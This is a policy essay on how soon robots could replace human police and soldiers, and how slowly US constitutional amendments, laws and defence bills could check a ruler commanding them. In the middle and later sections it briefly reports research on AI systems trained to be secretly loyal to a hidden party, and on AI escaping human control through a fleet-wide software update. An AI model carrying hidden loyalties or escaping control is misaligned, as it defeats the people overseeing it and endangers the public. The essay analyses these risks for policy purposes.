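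In the United States, automation has gone furthest in choosing targets. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, writes in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI tools helped the military plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. US police use remote-controlled robots mostly for bomb disposal. In 2016, Dallas police used one to deliver the explosives that killed a gunman, and an officer set off the charge.

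No country is therefore close to robotic enforcement. Ukraine has enough machines but needs people to drive them. China's traffic robots work without human operators but can't use force.

### Why enforcement could come sooner

Armed drones are already available in large numbers. In an opinion essay, Lacey says that Ukraine makes eight million a year and aims to double that within a year. Eight million would be half of all the drones that Denain and Rivière estimate the world made in 2025, so the two figures may cover different kinds of drone. Whatever the exact number, world production of the small, cheap attack drones that pilots steer by video passed two million a year, and Ukrainian makers started in small workshops, without purpose-built factories.

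Drones can watch, chase and kill, but they can't make an arrest or hold a building. The number of ground robots a ruler needs therefore depends partly on how many people the ruler is willing to kill. A ruler prepared to bomb every gathering could rely mostly on drones, but clearing a square without a massacre would take machines that can push, grab and carry. Even Lacey, who expects AI to run the opening campaigns of future wars, thinks holding ground will still take soldiers.

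The number of operators matters as much as the number of machines. A million robots with a driver each would depend on a million people, any of whom could refuse, so they would not count as robotic enforcement. According to Lacey, the US military research agency DARPA found that one person could control 110 drones 97% of the time, and China has claimed 200. At 110 machines per operator, 100,000 machines would need about 900 operators on duty, or about 4,000 to cover every hour of the week. A ruler could choose that many people for their loyalty. But those results are for flying drones, and supervising robots in a crowd is harder because they may all need decisions at once.

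Surveillance could further reduce the number of machines needed, because police who arrest organizers before a protest need fewer riot officers to control it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers to watch 16 million people, and AI could do much of that listening and reading. Forethought's coup report argues that governments rarely enforce some laws because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labor would let a ruler enforce those laws selectively against opponents.

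Surveillance doesn't remove the need for force. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in one of the most closely watched countries in the world. The Stasi knew about the march, but the regime still needed armed men willing to stop it, and the security forces held back.

A ruler might also take over machines that other people have bought. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organization RAND, project that robots worldwide will greatly outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. They warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. They are concerned about foreign states, criminals and AI that escapes human control, but a government could do the same by ordering a manufacturer to send the update. They count drones, self-driving cars and warehouse robots,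 most of which would be useless against a crowd, although cars could block roads. If humanoid robots became common in homes and factories, the police could use those instead of buying their own.

### Why adoption could take longer

New US weapons take 12 years on average to reach service members, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a December 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The average is growing, and GAO's yearly review of 104 costly programs put it at over 12 years. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is wrong, because 12 years is the total time to deliver a weapon, not the delay.

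The Pentagon has a faster route meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years, but it often fails because programs enter it too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs started on it with immature technology, including some that had not shown that the basic idea worked. The Navy's MQ-25, an unmanned aircraft that flies from carriers, is two and a half years late in becoming ready for use.

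These averages come from expensive aircraft, ships and missiles, so they probably overstate how long a government would take to buy a robot that a factory already sells. A better comparison is Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. At the end of that period, press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds. Even this high-priority order for small machines missed its target, but by months or a few years rather than a decade.

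Ukraine moved much faster. Its government paid for its first ground robots and opened the first school for their operators in November 2024. Less than two years later, robots were completing over 30,000 missions a month. This was partly because units could choose their own equipment. A computer system verifies each completed mission and awards points, which units can spend on equipment in an online market. Ukraine also had a strong motive, because each delivery by robot spared a soldier from making it under fire. Most police forces lack that motive, but a ruler who distrusts his own police has another reason to adopt robots.

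Buying robots doesn't make them useful straight away. Griessel reports that Ukraine's many models lack common standards, which makes them hard to run in large numbers. War on the Rocks is more positive, reporting that common standards let more than 200 manufacturers supply machines that work almost as a single fleet. In both accounts, the force still needs operators, spare parts and repair crews near the front. A government that replaced its riot police with robots could therefore come to depend on mechanics. It would need fewer mechanics than police, and they would not have to face the crowd, but they could still refuse to work.

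Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will generally be adopted slowly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people and organizations work to use those products. The last step is the slowest, and they expect it to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, a shift that took about 40 years. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations there demand reliability before they hand over control.

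The argument is weaker for armed police work, although the obvious danger of that work seems to imply a long lag. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the caution they describe comes largely from people who would be blamed for accidents, such as managers, regulators and insurers. A ruler trying to escape accountability has less reason to wait for a robot that never shoots the wrong person. The argument is stronger for democracies at peace. The United States has about 18,000 separate police agencies, each with its own budget and answerable to its own voters, and no president could order them all to buy robots.

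A ruler has a selfish reason to test robots carefully, because they might obey someone else. Forethought's coup report warns that an AI company's leaders, or a foreign spy, could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and that the usual tests might not reveal it. If a dictator replaced his guards with such machines, whoever they were loyal to could have him killed. Careful rulers might therefore buy from several companies and keep human units for years as insurance, as they have long kept rival armed forces to watch each other. A ruler who expected a coup next month would probably deploy the robots without these precautions.

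Ukraine's experience suggests that a government in a hurry would need about two years to get from the first purchase to routine use. Some of that time would overlap with the factory build-up, and needing 100,000 machines instead of a million would save almost three years if output doubles yearly. The added adoption time and the saved production time roughly cancel, so five years still seems reasonable for the middle case. The slow case could take well over 15 years in a country that buys robots as slowly as the Pentagon buys aircraft. None of the three cases is much of a guide to a coup that needs only a few thousand machines, because a single factory could supply them within weeks of having a suitable design.

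## Constitutional amendments

A later ruler can't undo a constitutional amendment with an ordinary law or an order, which makes it one of the most durable checks. In the United States it is also one of the slowest to adopt. Congress last sent an amendment to the states in August 1978, and too few ratified it. Some other countries can change their constitutions within weeks, but rulers there can remove limits on themselves just as fast.

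### The American procedure

Most of the time goes into the campaign to persuade Congress, which has no deadline and no fixed steps.

The House and the Senate must each pass the text of an amendment by two-thirds of the members present. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president's approval isn't necessary, according to Justia's *Proposing a Constitutional Amendment*, so a president can't veto a limit on the presidency. This stage is quick when enough members agree. In March 1971, the Senate passed the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18, and the House passed it 13 days later.

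Three-quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must then ratify the text. Almost every state legislature has two chambers and either can refuse, so one chamber in each of 13 states is enough to block an amendment. The 13 least populous states have under 5% of the country's people. *Ratification of Amendments to the U.S. Constitution* (Huckabee 1997) counts at least seven states that require more than a simple majority in one or more chambers. Since 1917 Congress has set a ratification deadline for nearly every amendment, usually seven years.

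The states can also start the process. If 34 state legislatures apply, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments. This has never happened, and nobody knows whether the applications would have to match or how to limit a convention to one subject. The threat of a convention has still put pressure on Congress. The states were one application short of forcing a convention on the direct election of senators when the Senate finally passed the amendment, even though it changed how senators won their own seats.

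### Ratification times and failures

The states took a mean of 617 days, or about a year and eight months, to ratify each of the first 26 amendments. USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, describes this as the average for all 27, but the figure leaves out the 27th. That amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election. Congress sent it to the states with the Bill of Rights in 1789, and they finished ratifying it in 1992, nearly 203 years later.

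The 617-day figure also counts each of the ten amendments in the Bill of Rights separately, although the states ratified them together. The table uses Huckabee's dates to show how much these choices matter.

| Time from leaving Congress to ratification | Days |
|---|---|
| Fastest: the 26th Amendment, on voting at 18 | 100 |
| Median, with the Bill of Rights counted once and the 27th left out | 342 |
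| Mean, on the same basis | 515 |
| Mean, with the Bill of Rights counted as ten | 617 |
| Slowest apart from the 27th: the 22nd Amendment, on presidential term limits | 1,439 |
| Mean of all 27 | 3,335 |
| The 27th Amendment | 74,003 |

All of these times are for amendments that Congress had passed and the states later ratified. By September 1997 members of Congress had introduced 10,980 proposals. Congress sent 33 of them to the states, or about one in 330, and the states ratified 27. An idea's odds are better than that, because proposals lapse at the end of each two-year Congress and sponsors have to introduce them again, so the same idea can be counted several times, but Congress is still clearly the main obstacle.

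Since 1978 the Senate has come within one vote of passing an amendment several times, including on a balanced budget in 1986 and 1997 and on flag burning in 2006. A gap of 48 years is long but not unprecedented, as the states ratified no amendments between 1804 and 1865. USAFacts points out that ratifications come in clusters. These followed the Civil War and accompanied the reform movements of the 1910s and the 1960s. A political upheaval over AI might start another cluster, but planners can't rely on that.

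An amendment's status can also remain disputed after Congress passes it. Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment, against sex discrimination, to the states in 1972, and 35 ratified it. Four then withdrew their approval, and a fifth declared that its approval would lapse at the original deadline. Congress extended the deadline to 1982, but no more states ratified by then. Three others did so between 2017 and 2020, but the Archivist of the United States, who certifies amendments, has not certified this one. Courts have not settled whether a state may withdraw its approval. A similar dispute over an amendment restricting a president's armed robots would be awkward, because the president appoints the archivist.

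### From first demand to ratification

The campaign for women's suffrage began in July 1848, when a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, demanded the vote. Senator Aaron Sargent introduced the wording that became the 19th Amendment in January 1878. The Senate voted it down in 1887 and did not vote on it again until 1914. Campaigners meanwhile worked state by state, and women had full voting rights in 15 states by the time Congress passed the amendment in June 1919. Members of Congress from those states already faced women voters at elections. Ratification took another 441 days and was completed in August 1920, 72 years after the Seneca Falls convention.

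Proposals to lower the voting age from 21 to 18 reached Congress in October 1942, just before it lowered the draft age to 18. Jennings Randolph, first as a representative and later as a senator, introduced the amendment 11 times. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age by ordinary law instead. The Supreme Court ruled that December that Congress could do this for federal elections but not for state ones, so many states faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters. Congress passed the amendment three months later, and the states ratified it in 100 days, more than 28 years after the 1942 proposals.

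That campaign ended about six months after the Supreme Court's ruling, and other amendments have also followed fairly soon after a shock. The interval in each row below starts from the shock, and which event to treat as the shock is a judgement.

| Amendment | Shock | Years from shock to ratification | Years spent on ratification alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th: limits lawsuits against states | Supreme Court ruling against Georgia, February 1793 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
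| 12th: separate votes for president and vice president | Deadlocked presidential election, February 1801 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 22nd: two-term limit for presidents | Franklin Roosevelt's fourth election win, November 1944 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 25th: presidential succession and disability | John F. Kennedy's assassination, November 1963 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 26th: vote at 18 | Supreme Court ruling on the voting age, December 1970 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

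These amendments were all ratified, but a shock does not guarantee ratification. After the Supreme Court struck down federal child labor laws in 1918 and 1922, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924. Only 28 states ratified it. Congress passed a new child labor law in 1938 instead, and the Court, which had changed its view by then, upheld it in 1941.

An amendment on a question that few people had debated beforehand might take two to six years after a shock, if it succeeded at all. In the middle case, robotic enforcement arrives five years after AGI, so if the shock came around the same time as AGI, the amendment could arrive just before or just after robotic enforcement. The amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 went much faster because Congress had been debating the question since the Second World War and a text was ready.

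The 22nd Amendment is the closest of the five to a check on AI-enabled force, because it limits presidents personally. It also took the longest. Congress exempted Harry Truman, who was president at the time. An exemption like that makes it easier for the president's own party to accept a limit, but a limit on robot forces would be of little use if it exempted the president who was buying them.

### From ratification to operation

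The 15th Amendment, which the states ratified in February 1870, forbade them to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states got around it with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence. It did not begin to work reliably across the South until about 95 years after ratification, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965 and the federal government sent its own officials to register voters.

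The 22nd Amendment worked without an enforcement statute or inspectors because anyone can check whether a person has won two presidential elections. Dwight Eisenhower, the first president it bound, left office when his second term ended. But hardly anyone outside the government could check which orders a police robot would obey. An amendment restricting such robots would probably need a statute and inspectors before it worked, and setting those up would take time beyond ratification. A ban on armed police robots would be easier to check than a rule about their software, since people could see the robots in the street.

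### Faster constitutions

Elsewhere, a government that has the votes can change the constitution very quickly. The starting points in the table differ because some of these changes began as a bill and others as a political announcement.

| Country | Change | Start and finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Removed the two-term limit on the presidency | State media published the proposal on 25 February; the legislature passed it on 11 March | 2 weeks |
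| Germany, 2025 | Loosened borrowing limits, mainly for defence and infrastructure | Party leaders announced the plan on 4 March; it took effect on 25 March | 3 weeks |
| Hungary, 2011 | Replaced the whole constitution | Lawmakers introduced the bill on 14 March and passed it on 18 April | 5 weeks |
| South Korea, 1987 | Introduced direct presidential elections and a single five-year term | The ruling party conceded on 29 June; voters approved the text on 27 October | 4 months |
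| Australia, 2023 | Would have created an Indigenous advisory body | The government introduced the bill on 30 March; voters rejected it on 14 October | 6.5 months |

Germany requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament to amend its constitution. The parties behind the plan called back the outgoing lower house to vote, because opponents would hold more than a third of the seats in the newly elected one. So the three weeks partly reflect a known deadline, the first sitting of the new house.

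Referendums add months and a large risk of failure. In Australia, the vote has to take place two to six months after both houses pass the bill, according to Albert's *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*. A change needs a majority of voters nationally and majorities in at least four of the six states. Australians have approved only 8 of 45 proposed changes since 1901, the last in 1977. Referendums have been less of an obstacle in Ireland, where voters have to approve every change to the constitution and have approved about 30 since 1972.

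Researchers disagree about how much the formal rules matter. In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz scored how hard different constitutions are to amend, with the United States near the top, and found that countries with harder procedures amended less often. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's habit of amending its constitution predicted future changes better than its rules did. Both studies measure how often countries amend their constitutions, not how long each amendment takes. If Ginsburg and Melton are right, the decades without a new American amendment are a reason to expect few in the future, because politicians who never amend the constitution get used to working around it.

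### Speed also helps rulers who want fewer limits

In 2010 Fidesz, the party of Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with about 53% of the vote. Those seats were enough to amend the constitution without any other party. Fidesz soon cut back the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws. An older clause required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for drafting a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal that clause, so Fidesz repealed it and wrote a new constitution alone. When the court later struck down some of the party's laws, Fidesz put several of them into the constitution so that the court couldn't strike them down again.

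In January 2025, US Representative Andy Ogles introduced an amendment to let Donald Trump serve a third term. Like any amendment, it would need approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and from 38 states. China's rulers removed a similar limit on presidential terms two weeks after publishing their proposal to do so, and only two of almost 3,000 legislators voted against it.

Some countries try to slow bad changes without preventing good ones. Germany's constitution can change in weeks, but no majority may remove its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles. Most countries rely on delays, and Albert describes several kinds. Italy requires at least three months between two rounds of debate in each house. Denmark, Norway and Sweden require an election between the first parliamentary vote and the last, so voters can remove a government that is trying to entrench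 itself. In Spain, nobody may start an amendment during a war or a state of emergency.

The same delays also slow the adoption of new checks. If Spain declared an emergency after a robot attack, its parliament couldn't begin to add a constitutional safeguard until the emergency ended. A ruler might prolong the emergency to block the safeguard. Still, the Spanish rule seems right for a country whose main worry is a coup, because a plotter who had just seized parliament would want to amend the constitution quickly.

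South Korea's 1987 amendment is the most encouraging of the fast cases because it added limits on presidents. But its passage depended heavily on the government's need for human soldiers to stop protests. Huge crowds had been protesting for weeks against the military-backed government, which considered sending in the army and then backed down. A government that could clear the streets with machines would have had much less reason to concede.

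### Proposals for an AI amendment

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the idea of a constitutional amendment, without drafting one, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* covered on 26 January 2026. His main concern was surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he accepts that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal but thinks AI could create situations that existing law didn't foresee. He therefore supports new civil-liberties laws and perhaps an amendment. He also fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, which is close to the prospect of robots replacing soldiers and police.

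Six months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for measures short of an amendment. He complained that AI can be transformed in the years Congress takes to act. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for the police, and perhaps giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for those that remain. An ordinary law could do both, though a later Congress could repeal it.

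Greece has gone furthest towards putting AI into a national constitution. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis outlined his plans for a revision in a letter to his party's lawmakers on 2 February 2026, according to The Press Project's *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles*. He presented the detailed proposals in May. The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026) reported that he cited risks to democratic government and to humanity. The proposed clause would require AI to serve individual freedom and the well-being of society, so as to reduce its risks and make use of its benefits.

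Amending the Greek constitution takes two parliaments. The current one decides which changes to consider, and the next one settles the wording and adopts it. Fakti's *Гръцкият парламент одобри на второ гласуване предложенията за конституционни промени* (2026) explains that if at least 180 of the 300 lawmakers support a change in the first parliament, 151 votes are enough in the second. If between 151 and 179 support it, the second parliament needs 180. The AI clause got 161 votes in July and again in September, when 95 lawmakers voted against it and 37 answered "present", according to Newsbeast's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). It will therefore need 180 votes in the next parliament. Skai, a Greek broadcaster, takes a "present" vote as a sign that lawmakers want to decide later. If all 37 voted yes, the clause would have 198 votes, but the election due in spring 2027 will change the makeup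 of parliament.

The clause could therefore become part of the constitution about a year and a half after Mitsotakis's letter, which is fast compared with American amendments. It would do little against robotic enforcement, because it doesn't mention force, weapons or the police. A government could claim that its police robots served the well-being of society, and judges would have to decide whether that was true. An opinion article in To Vima warned that a constitutional reference to AI might carry no legal commitment. Albert notes that Greece also allows no further revision for five years after completing one. If parliament adopted the vague wording in 2027, nobody could strengthen it until 2032, by which time the fast case for robots might already have happened.

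In the United States, the existing draft amendments deal with other problems. In March 2026, a bipartisan group in Minnesota proposed a state amendment for that November's ballot declaring that AI has no right to free speech. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* that critics feared it would also restrict people who use AI to write or speak. The eight months between the bill and the planned vote suggest that states could amend their constitutions much sooner than the country could. A state amendment could bind state and local police, but not federal troops.

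Move to Amend's *Proposed Amendment to the Constitution* gives the text of a federal amendment, introduced in February 2025, that would deny constitutional rights to corporations and other artificial entities. It could make it harder for AI companies to challenge regulation in court, but it isn't aimed at how a government uses its own robots. The proposal closest in spirit to a check on robotic enforcement is *Constitutional Amendment I*, a private draft by the anonymous blogger janewandersreflections. It would forbid courts from delegating judgments to AI and would make a human judge personally responsible for every decision. A similar rule could cover decisions to use force against the public, but no member of Congress seems to have introduced one.

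One objection to any such amendment is that AI changes too fast for constitutional language. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a review of Amodei's essay, Frazier (2026) urged lawmakers to put expiry dates in AI laws because their definitions may not fit future systems. An amendment that relied on a definition of AI would have the same problem and be far harder to correct. A rule requiring a named person to authorise each use of force against civilians would have to define "use of force" and "authorise", but not AI. Lawyers have long argued over the first term, but the second would raise a new question, because one officer could approve the actions of a thousand robots with a single keystroke.

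## Major legislation, from bill to working rules

An ordinary law needs far fewer votes than a constitutional amendment, and a legislature in a hurry can pass one within days. Getting it to work usually takes longer than that. Two well-documented laws each took about three years to pass. After passage, one took seven months to start working, and the other will take about four years.

### From bill to enforceable rule

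A successful bill in the US Congress takes about nine months on average to go from introduction to the president's signature, according to Quorum, a company that tracks legislation. This average understates how long passing a law can take, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. The measured time therefore can't exceed about two years, even if a bill's supporters have been trying for much longer. Most bills fail, and of the roughly 19,000 introduced in the Congress that ended in January 2025, fewer than 300 became law.

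Federal agencies then often have to write rules. An agency normally publishes a draft, collects and answers public comments, and publishes a final version. The White House reviews the important rules. In 2009 GAO examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to almost 14. The sample is small, so four years is only a rough guide. US law exempts military matters from the comment stage, so the Pentagon could write rules for its own robots faster than the Justice Department could write them for the police.

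In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the same text. Between 2014 and 2019 they settled most laws at the first reading, which took about 18 months on average. The duties in many EU laws then start a year or more later.

### Wiretaps and the AI Act

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a useful precedent because it limited a president's secret use of a powerful technology. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The following month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, which documented decades of wiretapping without warrants. Gerald Ford's administration backed a bill in March 1976, but the Senate never voted on it. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a new version in May 1977, and Jimmy Carter signed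 it in October 1978.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act took 17 months to pass counting from Kennedy's second bill, and 31 months counting from the 1976 bill. The longer figure is the better measure of build time because both bills had the same central idea, that intelligence agents should need a judge's approval for a wiretap. The new court had its judges by May 1979, and it could start that soon because it borrowed seven sitting federal judges and applied a simple rule.

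The rule failed after the attacks of September 2001, when George W. Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without the court's approval. The public learned of this four years later. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify that the programme was legal. Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme. Although a law and a court were in place, the president gave way only when his own officials refused to go along.

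The EU's AI Act went more slowly. The Commission published its first plans in February 2020 and a proposal in April 2021. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament added duties for general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had not covered. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the Council gave final approval in May 2024, and the Act entered into force in August.

The Act's bans applied from February 2025, including one, with exceptions, on police use of live face recognition in public places. Duties for "high-risk" systems depend on technical standards, which the European standards bodies did not finish in time, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The EU adopted the delay in under nine months, after taking over three years to create the duties. Duties for systems in sensitive fields, including some police work, now start in December 2027 instead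 of August 2026. Those for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

| Stage | FISA | AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| First inquiry or plan to formal proposal | 14 months | 14 months |
| Proposal to adoption | 31 months | 37 months |
| Adoption to operation | 7 months | 42 months for sensitive fields, 50 for products |
| Build time, from proposal to operation | About 3 years 2 months | About 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months |

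The difference in the last stage comes mostly from what each law requires. FISA required one government to get an order before listening in, while the AI Act requires thousands of companies to show that their systems are accurate, robust and open to human oversight. Someone has to define how to measure those qualities.

Lawmakers who want to limit police robots face a similar choice. They could forbid police from using an armed robot against a crowd without a judge's order, a rule that existing courts could apply soon after the law passed. Or they could require every police robot to refuse unlawful orders reliably, which would need tests that nobody has yet agreed on. If work began only at AGI, the first rule might still be ready within the five years of the middle case, but the second probably would not.

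The AI Act would do little to limit the use of robots as soldiers or police, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and does not ban armed police robots.

### Laws passed in days or weeks

George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The Justice Department had sent Congress a draft within about a week, including some wiretapping powers that Congress had declined to grant in 1996. The final bill went from introduction to signature in three days, although both chambers had passed earlier versions. The Senate approved it 98 to 1.

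Critics of crisis laws often claim that haste enlarges executive power. The cases below fit that claim.

| Law | Event | Time from event to final approval | Effect on the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, US, 1964 | Reported attack on US ships | 6 days | Let the president expand the war in Vietnam |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, US, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 7 days | Let the president choose whom to fight over the attacks |
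| Enabling Act, Germany, 1933 | Reichstag fire | 24 days | Let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 45 days | Widened surveillance powers |
| War Powers Resolution, US, 1973 | Disclosure of secret bombing in Cambodia | About 4 months | Limited military action without Congress's approval |
| Privacy Act, US, 1974 | President Nixon's resignation | About 5 months | Limited how agencies use personal records |
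| Martial Law Act revision, South Korea, 2025 | President Yoon's martial law | 7 months | Barred troops and police from the Assembly without the speaker's approval |

All four laws that passed within seven weeks gave the executive more power, and the three that limited its power took months. These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the pattern holds, but they suggest reasons for it. In the first weeks after an attack, the executive has the secret information, the lawyers and often a list of powers it already wanted, and few legislators want to be the ones who delayed.

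The limits also passed when the ruler they were aimed at was weak or gone. Richard Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution, and Congress overrode him during the Watergate scandal. Nixon had resigned before the Privacy Act passed, and South Korea's court had removed Yoon before the Assembly changed the martial law rules. Lawmakers can't count on a ruler with loyal robots being weakened or removed in the same way.

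Preparation also mattered, because senators had been working on war powers bills since 1970 and had the text nearly ready when they learned about Cambodia. Forethought's policy paper concludes that reformers should have proposals ready before the next scandal, and it cites FISA as a law that a scandal made possible. The response also depends on the kind of scandal. If terrorists attacked a city with robots, the government would probably ask for more robots of its own. If police robots killed peaceful protesters, lawmakers might be willing to ban them, provided they already had a draft bill.

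### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its must-pass defence bill, every year since 1961, often with provisions that would never have got a vote of their own. The yearly intelligence bill is often passed as part of the NDAA, and the 2027 version is meant to be too, according to UA.News' *US senators urge removal of Israel provisions from defense act*.

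The main US limit on soldiers acting as police, the Posse Comitatus Act, became law in 1878 as part of an Army funding bill. It forbids using the Army to enforce domestic law unless another law allows it. Bills like this can also loosen limits. The defence bill that President George W. Bush signed in October 2006 widened the president's power to use troops at home in disasters and disorder, despite objections from the country's governors. Congress repealed the change 15 months later in another defence bill.

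The bill for fiscal year 2027 could carry the first US statute on how autonomous weapons must work. It moved quickly through its early stages:

- **26 May 2026:** The House Armed Services Committee released its text, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.
- **4 June:** That committee approved it by 44 votes to 12.
- **8 June:** Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a separate bill on autonomous weapons and military AI.
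- **Mid-June:** The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill, with much of the Coons-Reed text already in it.
- **14 July:** Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill.
- **22 July:** The House passed its version.

The Coons-Reed text went from introduction to a committee-approved bill within a week. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to test it against opponents who adapt, and log failures and near misses. No AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The text would also put the review process in the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law, so a defence secretary could no longer cancel it alone.

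Some of this came from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House bill has a narrower measure, a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents across the Pentagon.

These rules would do more against malfunctions than against a coup. They require commanders and operators to take responsibility for the use of force, but a commander loyal to the president could do that while carrying out an illegal order. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the text does not require a second person's consent or ban using the weapons against Americans, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The text also urges the Pentagon to use as much autonomy and AI as it can. The record-keeping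 could still help investigators find out who ordered an attack. But the office that would have to check the weapons' performance faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Even a "must-pass" bill can stall. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence policy bill because they opposed the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that by December some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades. Congress passed no intelligence bill for the fiscal years 2006 to 2009.

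On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap spending measure. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report his view that the defence bill can pass if it is attached to another bill. Negotiators had not yet published the compromise, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it kept the autonomous-weapons rules.

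Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will start again. Greenberg Traurig expects Reed, who co-wrote the autonomous-weapons text, to chair the Senate committee (*Defense Readout*, 2026). Failure this winter might therefore delay the effort by about a year rather than end it. If the work began at AGI, a year would be between a third and all of the time available in the fast case for robots.

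### Troops at home

The Insurrection Act, which dates from 1807, is the main exception to the ban on soldiers acting as police. In *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, Goitein (2022) describes it as vague and rarely used, and says it gives the president broad but not unlimited power to deploy the military inside the country. A president with an automated army could use the same power to send robots.

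Senator Richard Blumenthal first introduced a bill to restrict the Insurrection Act in 2020, according to a Senate press release reposted by Capitol Releases. He and his colleagues introduced the latest version, the *Insurrection Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 12 June 2025. It would narrow and clarify when a president may use troops for law enforcement, according to *Wyden and Merkley Introduce Legislation to Check Presidential Power*, from Sen. Jeff Merkley's office. All 22 senators behind it are Democrats or caucus with them. The Senate sent the bill to the Armed Services Committee. The House version went to committee on 23 June 2025, and FastDemocracy's *HR 4076* (2025) lists no votes on it.

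Legal scholars still disagree about what a reform should contain. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, wants to replace the scattered old laws with a single statute that sets enforceable limits and lets judges review a deployment. Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference*, would go further by removing the president's power to send troops because someone is obstructing the law, and by stopping judges from deferring to the president's account of the facts. Ending that deference would matter more with robots, because the president would no longer have to persuade officers who doubted the facts, and judges would be the main people left to convince.

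The new Congress will have the votes to bring such a bill to the floor but probably not to make it law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and at least 259 in the House. If Donald Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would have to win over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

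Attaching the reform to the defence bill would improve its chances, because a veto would then also block the military's yearly programme. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him nine days later. Otherwise the reform may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, close to nine years after Blumenthal's first bill.

### Armed robots and the police

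A federal ban on armed robots in American streets is only an idea. Amodei accepts fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies but sees no justification for using them against Americans. He points out that the military already faces some limits at home, so the bigger gap is in law enforcement. He put the ban on a list of ideas to consider, whereas Anthropic has published legislative proposals on testing AI models and on job losses. The bills listed by the Arms Control Association came mainly from Democrats, so a sponsor might be easy to find, but a ban covering the police would go beyond the usual subjects of a defence bill. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has at least drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons, according to Forethought's policy paper.

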